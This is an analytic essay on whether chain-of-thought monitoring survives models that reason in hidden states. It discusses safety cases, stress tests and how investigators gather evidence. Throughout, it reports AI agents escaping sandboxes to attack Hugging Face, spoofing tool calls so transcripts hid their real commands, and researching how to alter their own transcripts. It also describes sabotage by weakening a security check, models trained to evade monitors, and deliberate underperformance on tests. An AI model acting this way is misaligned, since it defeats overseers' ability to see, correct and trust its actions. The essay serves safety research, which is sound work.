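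The premise that someone reads the text failed a few months later, in a case that didn't involve latent reasoning. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July wrote readable reasoning throughout. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, later explained that the company had mistakenly thought its sandboxes could contain models during tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its production guardrails would have detected the attack. Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the company has since begun scrutinising its agents' chains of thought, tools and actions much more closely.

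### What each design changes

Suppose a deception takes 40 dependent steps and one run through the model's layers can do 12. By the formula from the box puzzle, the model must write ⌈40/12⌉ − 1 = 3 intermediate results. If every loop did as much as a fresh run, two or three loops would reduce that to one, and four would reduce it to none. Real loops usually do less, and a network might find a shortcut. But the example shows that the need to write disappears task by task, starting with the shortest plans.

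| Design | Chains that can avoid text | What a monitor still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three loops | Somewhat longer than before | Shorter written reasoning |
| Dozens of loops | Much longer, up to a limit for each token | Perhaps only occasional checkpoints |
| Continuous thoughts with no limit | Any length | Perhaps only actions and answers |
| Diffusion with hidden states | Longer within one draft | Finished text, plus the drafts if someone saves them |

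With two or three loops, the premise that long chains of reasoning need text still holds, but in a weaker form. The no-CoT time horizon of Thinking Machines' research model rose from 16 to 37 seconds when it ran its looped layers three times instead of once. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the blog version of *Think Fast*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff put the doubling time of these horizons at roughly a year. At that rate, the two extra loops were worth a little over a year of ordinary progress, at least in a small model.

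Dozens of loops could weaken the argument far more. If Schwethelm and colleagues' estimate held that far, running a whole stack of layers 32 times would be worth about five stacks. The relationship Gould and colleagues found between layers and horizon would then imply a horizon about 60 times longer, three hours instead of GPT-5.5's three minutes. I would not put much weight on either extrapolation, since both rules come from much shallower models and most looped models stop improving after a few loops. But three hours would be long enough for a lot of sabotage. There would still be a limit for each token, provided the loops don't share an attention cache in a way that lets hidden results pass from one token to the next.

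Continuous thoughts remove that limit. A model could plan for as long as its response lasts and write down only its tool calls and its answer, so the premise fails. In the full-bandwidth transformer, the text would look unchanged, and a monitor could not tell from it how much reasoning had gone through the hidden channel. Existing models are far from this. HybridAgent's longest latent stretches were 256 steps, and the full-bandwidth model's hidden channel carried mostly short chains.

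The 28.6-fold increase in DiffusionGemma's opaque depth is a worst case for diffusion with hidden states, because it assumes that the states are unreadable and that the model uses the maximum of 48 passes. Engels and colleagues note that the model normally stops after 12 to 16, which cuts the depth to about a third of the worst case. A plan too long for one 256-token canvas still has to pass through finished text. To follow reasoning within a canvas, a monitor would have to read the drafts.

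Redwood Research warns that even a model that reasons in text might inherit some of the dangers of a latent reasoning model if a company trains it on the latent model's output.

### Loops compared with extra layers

Defenders of looping are right that the argument about scheming depends on how many serial steps a model can take between one token and the next, not on whether those steps share weights. But looped models are easier to deepen. Extra layers make pretraining slower and more expensive, and developers can't add them once a model is in use. A developer could do most of a looped model's training at a low loop count and raise the count later, with little or no fine-tuning. Competition would therefore be more likely to produce a looped model with 10,000 serial operations per token than an ordinary model with that many.

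More computation per token might also weaken the premise that the text means what it appears to mean. Before emitting each word, a model hiding a message inside innocent-looking reasoning has to decode the hidden message so far, advance both the secret task and the visible one, and choose a word that serves both. Extra loops would give it more computation for these steps, although ordinary frontier models may already have enough layers. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in this way.

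### How much hidden reasoning scheming takes

If scheming needs little reasoning, the argument that it must show in text is weak even for models that write out their steps. Korbak and colleagues leave that possibility open. They expect severe harms such as sabotage to need hard reasoning, but they don't expect every dangerous action to need it, particularly once companies routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, an agent that already has permission to edit a security check can weaken it by changing one line.

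The Hugging Face incident persuaded some safety researchers that a model needs less silent reasoning to scheme undetected than they had thought. Some agents learned to spoof tool calls, so that the transcript recorded one command while the computer ran another. A scheming model might only need to think of that trick silently. It could then do the rest of its planning inside the faked calls, where no monitor would see it.

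Details in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) make this less convincing. The agents arrived at the technique through days of shared research, mostly written down, and some apparently crashed their own machines along the way. The setup steps were visible in the transcript. The technique also did not let an agent see any output missing from the transcript, so an agent could not have used it to read back secret notes. OpenAI wasn't monitoring these runs, so their success is little evidence about whether the agents could have got past a monitor. A future model might find a better version, or find this one faster.

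There are also reasons to think that high-stakes scheming is hard. In one test described in *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, models read an email and sometimes deleted it, but almost never managed the other two steps needed to cover their tracks. People always completed the first three steps. A reply to that post argues that a model deciding whether to defect probably could not do all the necessary reasoning in one forward pass. The situation would be unfamiliar and its training data would not describe the company's safeguards precisely, so it would have to work out where it was, how people were watching it and when to act.

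Models that keep learning after release might know about the safeguards in advance. A reply to *13 Arguments* points out that this knowledge would not give a model more serial depth, so the model would still have to write down any reasoning that uses it. That is a good answer for an ordinary transformer, but a model with dozens of loops could have enough depth to use that knowledge without writing out its reasoning.

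### Useful notes and visible actions

A model that must write out some of its reasoning can still leave out the rest. In the box puzzle, 31 and 58 show the route but not why anyone wants to reach the twelfth box. A scheming coding agent could fill its chain of thought with accurate notes on which checks are slow, redundant or untested, then remove the one it wanted gone. It would need to write those notes, but its motive could stay in the hidden states because judging whether a change would be useful later takes little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that incriminating reasoning could stay hidden even on hard tasks.

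I think this objection weakens the argument more than the depth figures suggest. A chain of thought is most useful to a monitor when it contains the plan, and the plan may be a small part of the work. Extra loops make it easier to leave the plan out of the text, because the model can complete more of the steps from motive to action between one written note and the next.

A monitor could still watch what the model does, and in the example the weakened check would be visible in the code. Redwood Research argues that monitoring of actions and monitoring of reasoning depend on each other. A model that can reason in private can plan subtler actions, and a model whose actions nobody checks can do something crude that takes little reasoning. Losing readable reasoning therefore makes actions harder to judge. This loss matters least for theft or destruction, which look bad whatever the motive, and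 most for sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

### Where the safety case breaks

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turned the argument into something a developer could test. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. Developers had mostly argued that their models weren't capable enough to cause one, and Schulz wanted a replacement for when that stopped being true. The proposal makes two claims about each dangerous task, such as a model copying itself to an outside server:

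1. The model can't do the task without its chain of thought.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to do the task, a monitor will detect the dangerous reasoning.

The argument doesn't require the text to record all of the model's reasoning. The model may reason silently about harmless things or write irrelevant remarks, as long as it can't reason silently about the dangerous task. If some route to catastrophe needs no readable reasoning, the developer has to rule out that route with a separate argument.

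Switching off a model's thinking mode is not enough to test what it can do without its chain of thought. The model may reason in its reply instead, which makes it look more capable without a chain of thought than it is. It may also look less capable than it is, either because it deliberately underperforms or because it loses the extra token positions, which models can use for computation even when the tokens are meaningless filler.

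To test the monitor, Schulz recommends a method by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models more and more help in hiding their reasoning. They explained the monitor to the models, suggested strategies, gave them private space to plan, and finally trained them against the monitor. With enough training, the models evaded it completely. Schulz would assume that a widely used model will eventually read about any trick that works through a prompt, so a monitor has to withstand all such tricks.

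Loops undermine the claim that the model can't do the task without its chain of thought. A tester can still test this, but has to use the highest loop count the company might use, which makes the model more likely to succeed. If it succeeds, even a good monitor hardly helps, because the model doesn't need to write anything for the monitor to read. Raising the loop count later would also invalidate the earlier result.

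When a model reasons in continuous vectors, how the argument fails depends on how the tester classifies those vectors. If the tester treats them as part of the model's internal processing, they stay on during the test, and the model may do the dangerous task without writing any text. If the tester treats them as the chain of thought, the tester can remove them and may find the model harmless without them, but then the monitor has to be able to interpret the vectors. Schulz counts Coconut-style models as reasoning models and so needs a way to translate the vectors.

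The proposed solution is a separate translator model that would turn hidden reasoning into text only when the stakes warrant it. Because the translator would be trained separately, pressure to make the main model's reasoning short or presentable would not directly shape the translation. Coconut can already switch to text partway through its reasoning, but a scheming model would be an unreliable interpreter of its own thoughts. A separate translator avoids that problem unless the two models collude. Schulz leaves open how to tell a faithful translation from a plausible one. Natural language autoencoders, the closest existing approach, still produce false details, so this part of the safety case has no working replacement for now.

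### What investigators would lose

The Hugging Face investigation shows what written reasoning adds to a record of actions. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

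Messages and tool calls would have shown much of what happened, and even some motives, because the agents discussed their plans with each other. The reasoning showed what they didn't tell each other. Many were researching how to alter their own transcripts. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning was always about fooling the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts for signs of cheating. Without that reasoning, the research looks like an attempt to deceive the people overseeing them. Cheating on a test and hiding from human overseers call for different remedies, and only the second is close to scheming.

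The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR's account describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Without access to its reasoning, observers could not have distinguished it from an agent that had lost interest.

Investigators can sometimes manage without a written record of a model's reasoning. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* argues for careful ablations and counterfactuals, which rerun a model with parts of the situation removed or changed to see whether it still misbehaves. Some of these experiments need no chain of thought. But about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. METR could not query that model, so for most of the agents the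 investigators had only the record.

About 7% of the transcripts in that record contained spoofed tool calls, some activity was missing, and the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the text. The recorded reasoning could at least help to check the actions. After one successful test, for instance, an agent remarked in its chain of thought that the spoof had not returned the real output. The agents may have been candid because they seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning.

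### What would count as evidence

Redwood Research wants a full explanation of misbehaviour to cover what the model does, its motive, the situations that trigger it and what in training caused it. To call a latent reasoning model a schemer, an investigator would mainly need to establish the motive and the concealment without the model having stated them in writing. A single suspicious output or probe alarm could be an accident.

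The evidence would be stronger if, across many reruns, the model sabotaged its work when it had reason to think nobody was checking and behaved well otherwise, in a way that ordinary errors couldn't explain. Researchers could then look for a hidden state that predicted the sabotage, and alter it to see whether the sabotage stopped. In a looped model, they could also change the number of loops. If the deception worked with three loops and failed with one, while the model could still do the assigned task, that would suggest that the planning happened in the extra loops.

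Redwood proposes stress tests in which a model must complete a main task while covertly pursuing a harmful side task. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, then fine-tune the model. They would look especially for the largest reasoning steps that the model didn't write down. These tests measure whether a model could scheme in its hidden states, not whether it would choose to.

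No published case shows a latent reasoning model pursuing a secret goal of its own in steps it never wrote down. Among the closest cases, Ramjee's Coconut-style model planned immoral actions in its hidden thoughts, but Ramjee had trained it to do so. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found its misbehaviour on replayed coding tasks by reading its chain of thought. The Hugging Face agents hid their actions of their own accord, but they planned in readable text. The lack of a published case is weak reassurance, because misbehaviour often shows only in the chain of thought, as Engels and colleagues note, and this kind would not show there.
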